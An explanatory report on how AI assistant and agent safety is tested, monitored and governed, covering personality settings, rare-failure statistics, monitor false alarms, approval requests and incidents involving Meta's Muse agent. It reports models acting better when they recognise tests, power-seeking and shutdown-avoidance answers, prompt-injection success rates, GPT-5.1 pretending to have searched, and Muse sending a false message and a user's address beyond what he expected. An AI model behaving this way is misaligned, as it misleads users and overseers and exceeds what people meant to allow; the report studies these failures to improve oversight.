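OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* says that changing ChatGPT's personality does not change "the safety rules it follows". Users can choose styles such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, which do not normally affect code or draft emails. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes further controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm, which users can combine with any of these styles.

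The assurance is most convincing for rules that software enforces outside the model. Muse's Sentinel can block an unauthorised payment whatever the agent's persona, as long as the persona cannot change Sentinel's policies. Trained refusals are less certain, since they survived Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training but often failed against malicious personas. Accuracy is least protected. A model that wrongly agrees with a sad user about a medicine may not break any safety rule, so OpenAI could keep its promise while the user got worse advice.

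OpenAI's August system card divides the safety results by type of harm and reports separate results for users under 18. It does not divide them by personality or cover user-written personas. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for most use. That is sensible for measuring average safety, but a problem in a less popular setting may barely change the average. For example, if one personality produced 2.5% of answers and had a 20% error rate, compared with 10% for the rest, the overall rate would be only 10.25%.

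Agents add more settings to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that dots used at launch, acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A safety case based on the default persona should therefore claim only that the default is safe, unless the developer has evidence about other personas.

A developer could check whether style settings affect safety by giving the same model the same tasks under each personality. The tasks should include false beliefs, sad remarks, long personal conversations and, for an agent, bad instructions from the user. Graders should see the answers rewritten in a neutral style, so that a friendly tone doesn't influence their marks. The developer should also test a sample of the personas that users have written, because nobody can test them all.

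To show that changing the personality doesn't make a model less safe, a developer would have to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, such as two percentage points, and then show that the true difference is smaller. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a real one. OpenAI's August card describes the new model as comparable to the old one on extremism, although the new model scored 90.6% and the old one 94.3%. To rule out a two-point increase from an error rate of 10%, a developer would typically need about 2,800 questions for each personality. Software can ask and grade that many cheaply, so OpenAI could publish such a comparison for its standard personalities with every major update.

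## Can testing and monitoring show that a product is safe for hundreds of millions of people?

A test of 2,800 questions can show whether a cheerful personality makes an agent noticeably less accurate, but not whether the agent does something terrible once in a million conversations. Failures that rare matter because a product can be very safe for each user and still hurt a lot of people. Someone who talks to an assistant twice a day would meet a one-in-a-million failure about once in 1,400 years, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 of them daily.

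### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that testers give an agent 10,000 tasks and see no serious failure. If the agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

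*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a complication never happens because they haven't seen it in a run of operations.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
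|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 3 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so an agent that passes 10,000 tests may never fail. But the tests alone can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 50 scenarios and has software reword each one 200 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, for which the bound is about 6%.

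### How settings multiply the work

An assistant with eight personalities, two modes (text and voice), 40 languages and three age settings has 8 × 2 × 40 × 3 = 1,920 combinations. Running 10,000 tests on each would take 19.2 million tests. Spreading 10,000 tests across all of them would leave about five for each, and an agent could pass all five with a failure rate as high as 45%.

One bad combination is even harder to detect in pooled tests than one bad personality. If the joking personality failed one time in ten when speaking Portuguese to teenagers, and people used all 1,920 combinations equally, the overall failure rate would rise by only about 0.005 percentage points, which 10,000 tests would probably miss.

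Developers can reduce the work by testing as few as 320 combinations, which can include every possible pair of settings but may miss a fault caused by three settings together. They can also avoid retesting any software that never receives the personality's instructions.

Running 19.2 million tests is affordable at a cent each, but developers also have to grade the answers, and they normally use another model to do it. If that model wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 answers, it will produce about 19,200 false reports, and people will have to read through them to find any real failures.

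### Simulated users in long conversations

Many tests judge a single reply, but a companion or an agent may talk to the same person for months. To test longer conversations cheaply, developers have another model play the user. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues used simulated users to give 15 models the same tasks either all at once or piece by piece over several messages. The models performed 39% worse on average when the instructions came in pieces, partly because they guessed too early and then relied on those guesses.

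Safety training can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT might refer a suicidal user to a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), by October 2025 its latest models were more than 95% reliable on long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong.

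OpenAI doesn't say whether the 95% applies to single replies or whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, only about 8% of 50-reply conversations would contain no unacceptable replies. But the test used hard cases, so ordinary conversations should go better.

Simulated users are good for finding faults because they can try thousands of conversations overnight, but they are less useful for measuring how common those faults are. A model playing a lonely teenager writes what it has learned such teenagers write, but it doesn't become attached to anybody. When simulated conversations and trials with real users gave different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI relied on the trials.

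### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model may answer the same message differently each time, so a message that gets a safe reply in one test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the message's elicitation probability. They measure it for each message in a small test, then use the highest probabilities to predict the highest ones among many more messages.

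Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only the riskiest 1 in *n* messages reach. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a pattern that can be written as:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest messages in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 messages have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in messages moves the exponent a quarter of the way to zero. The formula assumes every further tenfold increase does the same. For the riskiest message in 10,000, the exponent is −2.25, a chance of about 0.6%. The riskiest in 100,000 has a chance of about 2%, and the riskiest in a million about 5%. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 test messages without seeing any dangerous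 replies.

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe product.

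In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They predicted the highest probability of such an answer with an average error of 0.05. A developer could use the same approach to test a sample of user-written personas and estimate how the worst of the full set will behave. However, multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act with access to a user's inbox.

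Forecasts that may be wrong by a factor of ten can justify delaying a release, but they are not accurate enough to certify that it is safe. The experiments also extended only to about 1,000 times as many messages as the test contained, and they relied on the assumption that real messages resemble the test messages. That assumption fails when an attacker deliberately keeps rewording a planted instruction.

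### Real traffic and staged release

Developers can make their tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI described removing identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. These tests showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, a fault that few people would have thought to test for.

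This method works less well for longer exchanges, because the real user can't respond to the new model's reply. For an agent, the developer also has to simulate the inbox and the shops. Past conversations don't include customers who arrive after an advertising campaign. A company also can't replay conversations if it can't read its users' data, which Meta promises will be the case for a later version of Muse.

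A staged release tests the product in real use instead. OpenAI isolates its models during research, then tests and closely monitors them while its staff use them, and adds protections against large-scale misuse when it releases them to the public. A company can then give the new version to a small share of customers before everyone else.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a service handles 100 million conversations a day. Releasing a new version to 1% of the service would produce about ten failures a day, compared with 1,000 in a full release. If users reported one in ten, the company would receive one complaint a day and might not connect it with the new version.

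To distinguish a real change from chance, the company should compare customers who have the new version with similar customers who still have the old one. It would need about 2.4 million conversations on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from one to two in 100,000. A service of this size could collect them in less than three days with 1% of its traffic on each version. A start-up with 10,000 conversations a day would need well over a year. Large companies can therefore learn about rare faults much faster than small ones, which is the best argument for the developers' belief in learning from release. These figures apply only if the company notices every failure. If it notices one in ten, it needs ten times as many conversations.

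A staged release is much better at catching sudden faults than ones that develop slowly. OpenAI rolled out its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day in April 2025, which left almost no time to learn from the first users. Even a careful release over two weeks would not show whether users become dependent after three months, and OpenAI changed the models behind dots sooner than that.

### How many users show signs of distress

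OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. The last column below applies OpenAI's October 2025 percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number the company reported that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
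| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up to get a total. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used software to detect matches in ChatGPT's traffic. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. For example, if the true share of users were 0.15%, the software might detect 90% of them and wrongly flag 1.05% of everyone else. If OpenAI believed the false-alarm rate was 1%, it would estimate the share at 0.21%, which is too high by almost half a million people. OpenAI published neither the detection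 rate nor the false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate its estimates are.

These are counts of distressed users, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. The estimate of emotional attachment is closer to a measure of harm, because the product may have caused the attachment.

We can't estimate the harm from bad replies without knowing how often ChatGPT gives them to these users. OpenAI says that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by about 65% for self-harm and psychosis and about 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rates before or after. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. If 0.05% of those showed signs of suicidal thoughts, that would be 1.25 million a day. OpenAI's statement is consistent with 1% of the replies to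 those messages being bad, which would be 12,500 a day, or with 0.01%, which would be 125.

OpenAI does give absolute scores for its pre-release tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm rose from 77% for the 15 August version to 91% for the October update. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

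Even experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians who rated the same replies reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. A test based on such ratings can show large improvements, such as the 52% fall in undesirable replies about self-harm between GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5, but it can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000, because disagreements about borderline cases would far outnumber the failures.

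The estimates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's default model more than once. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Prevalence figures need regular updates, broken down by age and model, because both the users and the product change.

### Why most alarms are false

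The same arithmetic affects automated monitoring, which looks for individual conversations that need a response. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, and that a monitor detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
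| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. The monitor is fairly accurate about each person, but so few people are at risk that the 1% of other people it wrongly flags greatly outnumber the 90% of at-risk people it correctly flags. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and says it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases.

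With 800 million users, this monitor would raise about nine million flags a week and miss 120,000 people at risk. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

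A second automated check could examine only the flagged users. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 correct flags and about 100 of the false ones. About 92% of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk instead of 150. Two models with similar training will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

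How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it does when its monitor flags a message. If the assistant only shows the number of a crisis line, a false alarm briefly irritates the user, so the company should set the monitor to flag even doubtful cases. An alert to a parent or the police can do real damage if it's wrong, so the company needs more certainty before sending one and will miss more people as a result. OpenAI has admitted that its software missed some people because it sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In October 2026, Chakarian reported on tests in which ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers failed to alert parents.

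Some of the mistakes agents make are easier to monitor than users' growing dependence because they leave a record. A wrong purchase produces a receipt and often a refund request, so the company can compare its monitor's flags with later customer complaints.

### What Waymo can count

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has much better evidence about the harm its product causes in use than any AI assistant company has published. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. It reports three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

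To build the benchmark for human drivers, Waymo's researchers take crashes from police records and include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where its taxis operate. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They also increase the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

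Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, notes that the institute counted a wider range of crashes than Waymo's own studies do.

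Even this record is too short to establish the death rate. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the reasoning behind the rule of three to calculate how far driverless cars would need to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. For 95% confidence, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has only now driven about that far.

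A good average safety record can also hide poor performance in a particular setting. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure. The company's benchmark covers surface streets, so it couldn't show how the cars compared with people on freeways. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have raised an injury rate even if the benchmark had covered freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. This problem is even greater for AI assistants, whose makers may replace the whole model several times a year.

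### A denominator and a comparison for assistants

Crashes per mile is a good measure of taxi safety because every passenger wants to travel some distance, and a longer trip offers more chances to crash. Assistants have no equivalent unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a terse agent sends ten messages per task and makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, while a chatty one sends 20 messages per task and makes a serious mistake in one out of 800. The chatty agent is worse for the customer, but it makes one serious mistake per 16,000 messages, compared with one per 10,000 for the terse agent.

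Each kind of harm therefore needs its own denominator and comparison group.

| Harm | Sensible denominator | Comparison group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchase or message | Tasks completed | People doing the same errands themselves | People don't record their own mistakes |
| Wrong medical answer | Medical questions | Search engines; nurse helplines | People may ask an assistant different questions |
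| Bad reply in a crisis | Conversations with a person in crisis | Trained crisis counsellors; the previous model | Experts disagree on what counts as bad |
| Emotional dependence | Months of use per person | People randomly assigned to a plainer version | It may take many months to develop |

Comparing an agent with people is most convincing for errands. A company could pay 1,000 people to do the same shopping tasks as its agent and count the wrong sizes, late deliveries and overpayments by each. Such a trial could measure common mistakes, but it would be too small to provide much evidence about rare and expensive ones.

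For emotional harm, it's much harder to know what would have happened without the product. A Waymo passenger would probably have taken another car, but someone who talks to an assistant at two in the morning might have called a friend, slept, or had nobody to talk to. Even randomly assigning users to different versions shows only which version is safer, not whether people would be better off with neither.

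The company also has to connect its logs with what happens in people's lives. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a limited attempt at this, which combined automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with a survey of users. Repeating such a survey with the same people every few months would come closer to measuring harm than counting unsuitable replies does.

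### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a weakness of all these methods except those that use live traffic. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Apollo Research later reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined.

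Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A clean result from a model that has noticed the test may therefore overstate how safely it will behave with customers. The rule of three can't correct for this, because its bound applies only to behaviour in tests, however many the developer runs.

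Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, which contain the typing errors, interruptions and odd requests that invented scenarios usually lack. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test, as Anthropic did, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. This works only as well as they can identify that activity.

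The objection is also weaker for honest mistakes than for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that can't tell a European shoe size from an American one will probably order the wrong shoes whether or not it suspects a test. Recognising a test could make a large difference to deception, or to decisions about when to ask permission. The most direct check is to compare how often the same failure occurs in tests and in live use. If an agent skips a required confirmation in one of 10,000 simulated purchases and in ten of 10,000 real ones, the simulation is misleading, whatever the reason.

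### The data a company would have to publish

Meta and OpenAI could settle much of this question with data that they already hold or could collect. For each major version of an agent, they would need to publish:

- the number of users, conversations and completed tasks, broken down by personality, language, mode and age group;
- a definition of a serious failure, written before the count begins, and the number of failures with a margin of error;
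- the share of real failures that the monitor detects, and the share of its flags that are wrong;
- failure rates for the same kinds of task in tests and in live use;
- results from randomly assigned groups of users, including some whom the company follows for at least a year;
- the date of every change to the model or system prompt, so that researchers can attribute each failure to the right version.

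The figures for the monitor take the most work to get. Someone has to examine a random sample of users, because studying only the people the monitor flagged can't show how many it missed. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a sample of 100,000 would include about 150 of them, enough to estimate a detection rate of 90% to within about five percentage points. At five minutes per person and $100 an hour, the review would cost around $830,000, which OpenAI could easily afford every year.

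The bigger problem is privacy, because clinicians would read the conversations of 100,000 people, nearly all of whom are in no danger. The company could ask for volunteers, but people with something painful to hide might be the least likely to agree. It could check for this without having clinicians read anyone else's messages, by comparing how often its monitor flags volunteers and other users.

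## Do permissions and approval requests keep the user in control?

Testing misses some failures, so Meta and OpenAI rely partly on their customers to catch an agent's mistakes. Muse and dots ask for approval before certain actions, and the user can refuse. This protects people who read the request and understand what will happen if they approve it. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, learned how much he had allowed Muse to do only after a stranger came to his building at night to collect a keyboard.

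### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval request gives the user control if it meets four conditions:

- It appears before the action, while the user can still refuse.
- It names the consequence as well as the technical step.
- The user understands it.
- Requests are rare enough for the user to read them.

A user who agrees to "Allow Muse to send Marketplace messages?" might well refuse "Give this buyer your home address so he can collect the keyboard at 9:15 tonight for $40?" because the first request describes a step but not its consequence.

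People often misunderstand permissions even when the description is accurate. Before an owner installed an app, Android phones used to list what it could do. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People had already decided they wanted the app by the time the list appeared, and an agent's request for access to an inbox usually comes at a similar moment.

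Asking for approval more often can weaken the user's control. According to Axios, Meta's executives recognised that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Suppose selling a keyboard takes 40 messages, and one contains the seller's address. If the agent asks about all 40, the seller might read a quarter of the requests properly. If it asks only about the one with the address, he might read that request properly nine times out of ten, which would make him more than three times as likely to notice the disclosure.

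Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of its approval requests. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the requests, most of which may have been fine. If one request in 100 was mistaken, a user who accepted 93 could have caught it, but if ten were mistaken, the user approved at least three of them. To find out how well users catch mistakes, a company would have to measure how often they refuse requests that it knows to be wrong.

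### One-off, standing and inferred permission

A one-off approval covers a single action, such as paying $55 for a particular pair of shoes. A standing permission covers every later action of the same type until the user withdraws it or it expires. With inferred permission, the agent concludes from the context, without asking, that the user would agree. For example, it may assume that a seller who has saved a pickup address wants buyers to have it.

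Standing permissions make agents practical, since few people would use one that asked for approval before every reply. Meta lets users limit these permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period. But even if a user selling a keyboard only lets an agent answer messages about that sale for one day, the permission may still cover a message inviting a stranger to the user's home. The permission would also need to limit what the agent can commit the user to.

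Users can also lose track of whether an approval they gave was one-off or standing. A dot's sign-in to a website looks like a one-off approval, but it remains in effect until the session ends.

Users and companies sometimes disagree about whether permission was given. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his granting that access. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, who replied that this integration was "entirely opt-in" and required the user to turn on two settings. Aten said he had turned on neither. Nobody has published the records that would settle the disagreement. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for Mac software, without naming Muse, because agents were gaining broad access to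 mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it.

### The sale of Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026, Robb listed an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle his listings for the day as an experiment. He had given the agent his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply to buyers without asking him each time (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026).

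Muse accepted an offer that Robb later called a "lowball price," gave the buyer the address when he asked for it, and agreed to a pickup. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reconstructs the evening from Muse's explanation to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. He left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating.

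Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened and said the false reply was "on me." It had already sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

David Singleton, the Meta executive who had defended Muse's security earlier that month, said on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar past cases Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission." Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, sensibly did not take a side that day, because the screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

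Robb then went through the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls." According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission request clearer.

Robb and the buyer eventually made amends. Robb lives in a building with security, and he pointed out that the same mistake could have been much worse for someone more vulnerable. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps but said he might reconnect it once Meta had improved it.

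### Where the safeguard failed

Robb and Meta ended up agreeing on most of the facts. Meta says the controls worked, because Muse sent Marketplace replies, which Robb had permitted. Robb objects that he had agreed to let Muse answer enquiries, but expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or sending anyone to his home.

The safeguard failed when Robb granted the standing permission. The request appeared before the action, and he saw it only once, so it met the conditions on timing and rarity. But it didn't make clear that "messages" included his address and an invitation, and he didn't realise this. Sentinel, Muse's check on outgoing actions, would then have had no basis for stopping the message, because a policy already allowed it. Even if Singleton's statement is true, it is a poor defence of the product. If an agent can send a stranger to an empty home without breaching any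 of the controls, Meta put them in the wrong place.

Meta's promised change to the wording should help the next user, but the user still has to decide at setup, before knowing who will buy the keyboard or when. Robb could have answered a second request with one tap just before the address left the account, and the request would also have shown him the price and the time. But he might not have answered for an hour, and the buyer might have bought another keyboard.

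Two of Muse's other mistakes had little to do with permission. Robb had allowed Muse to reply to buyers, but its reply "Yep I'm here!" was false. Muse also seems to have told a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. Both mistakes are failures of the model or the product around it. An approval request could have caught either one, but only if Robb had been asked to approve ordinary messages, which he was trying to avoid.

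### When someone plants an instruction

Robb's buyer was honest, but when a message contains a prompt injection, an approval request may be the last check before harm, because Muse Spark was susceptible to such attacks in Meta's own tests.

Measured attack success rates for other agents vary widely with the conditions. When Anthropic began testing its browser agent in August 2025, it ran 123 test cases. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of them without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. By that November, the company reported that about 1% of an adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded against its browser agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

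Outsiders have tested models from several companies. Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026 on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures can't be used as estimates for Muse or dots, because both products use newer models than any of those tested, and the competition left out the checks that a finished product may add around its model.

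Even a 1% success rate per attempt is high when an attacker can keep trying for free. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Approval requests reduce the danger only when users refuse the malicious ones. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests in general. If they accepted malicious requests at the same rate, approval would lower a 1% attack success rate only to 0.93%. Actions already covered by a standing permission don't get even that protection, because the user sees no request.

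### Shared conversations that strangers could read

In October 2026, Muse users learned that conversations they had deliberately shared could reach people they had never sent them to. Users shared a conversation by creating a link. According to Meta's help page, anyone with the link could open the conversation, and the link didn't expire. The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links without being given any of them.

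The fault was in how Muse built the web addresses. According to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026), each address had a random code long enough to resist guessing. But Muse put the code and the conversation's title in the hostname, the part of an address that a browser has to look up before it can load a page. Commercial services record such lookups and sell access to the records, so once somebody had opened a shared page, its title and code could appear in a searchable list.

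Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages, usually without an account. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a company's chief executive, a property investor's report with addresses and mortgage amounts, and a candidate's notes for a confidential interview with an AI lab. The notes included the name of the lab's internal contact and the meeting time.

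Claroc reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty on 8 October and published its research ten days later. Meta then said it had paused sharing while it reviewed the report and considered changes to how people could discover the links. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 pages tested after the suspension no longer opened, although their addresses stayed in the records. Those addresses include the titles, so a revealing title may still be readable even though the conversation isn't.

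The 6,800 links are all those Claroc found, and most may have exposed nothing private. Claroc did not ask the owners who the links were meant for. It found no evidence of misuse, but it couldn't establish whether anyone else had discovered the links.

A better approval request would have helped less here than in Robb's case. Even a user who had read Meta's help page carefully would have expected only the people who received the link to have it. Meta could have prevented the exposure by keeping the code out of the hostname, or limited it by requiring readers to sign in or by making links expire. Requiring a sign-in would make sharing less convenient, and expiry would annoy people who return to a page months later, but moving the code would have had no downside for users.

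Techlicious reports that in 2011 Meta, then called Facebook, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it.

### People who approved nothing

One of the shared pages was a workplace calendar that listed the weeks when dozens of employees would be away. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) notes that a fraudster could use such a list to impersonate somebody on holiday. A single person shared the page. The colleagues were not asked to approve this, and most probably never knew the page existed.

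Employers may not know either, because an employee can connect Muse to a work inbox without approval from the company's administrators. In a 2026 survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, 65% of organisations said they had found staff using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data. Of those organisations, 31% had found personnel data in the tools.

Ordinary personal use raises the same problem on a larger scale, because other people wrote most of what is in an inbox. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading its owner's messages also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions for Muse to map its users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and to share anonymised insights across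 its system.

Meta says that Muse learns about its users and the people they deal with from public information and from what users have "chosen to share," and that this information stays secure for each user. But a user can share a sister's email about her divorce without the sister having any say. Krištopaitytė (2026) finds in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that people in the sister's position cannot opt out.

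Withdrawing access later helps only a little. Ebrahim Bagheri, who teaches information studies at the University of Toronto, warned that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

Robb's buyer was also a third party. He made a wasted trip because Muse had agreed to a pickup in Robb's name, and while he waited, Muse falsely told him that somebody was home. He might have been more cautious if he had known he was talking to an agent. Labeling the messages as coming from an agent would have been little disadvantage to Robb, except perhaps for some lost bargaining power.

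An agent could not ask every person mentioned in an inbox for permission. A more practical rule would let it use other people's information for its owner's task but require the owner's approval before it shares that information with anyone else. The owner might still approve too quickly, but the request would have to name the people affected, and an owner who saw "This page lists 40 colleagues and when they will be away" might decide not to publish the page.

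### Limits that work when nobody is paying attention

Several safeguards can reduce harm even if the user approves every request by reflex. They differ a lot in their drawbacks and in which failures they would have prevented.

| Safeguard | Cost in usefulness | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The user has to step in for larger purchases | An expensive mistaken purchase | Robb's address; the shared conversations |
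| Reversible actions | Small for files; some work waits as drafts | Permanent loss of the files that an OpenClaw agent deleted from Summer Yue's Mac | Anything another person has already read |
| Delay before sending | Slower replies and some lost sales | Robb's pickup, if he had looked at his phone in time | Mistakes that nobody checks |
| One-use card number | Awkward for subscriptions and some refunds | Reuse of a stolen number | A wrong purchase with a valid number |
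| Purchase protection | Somebody has to pay for the cover | Loss of money on goods that never arrive | The wrong shoes, delivered in good condition |
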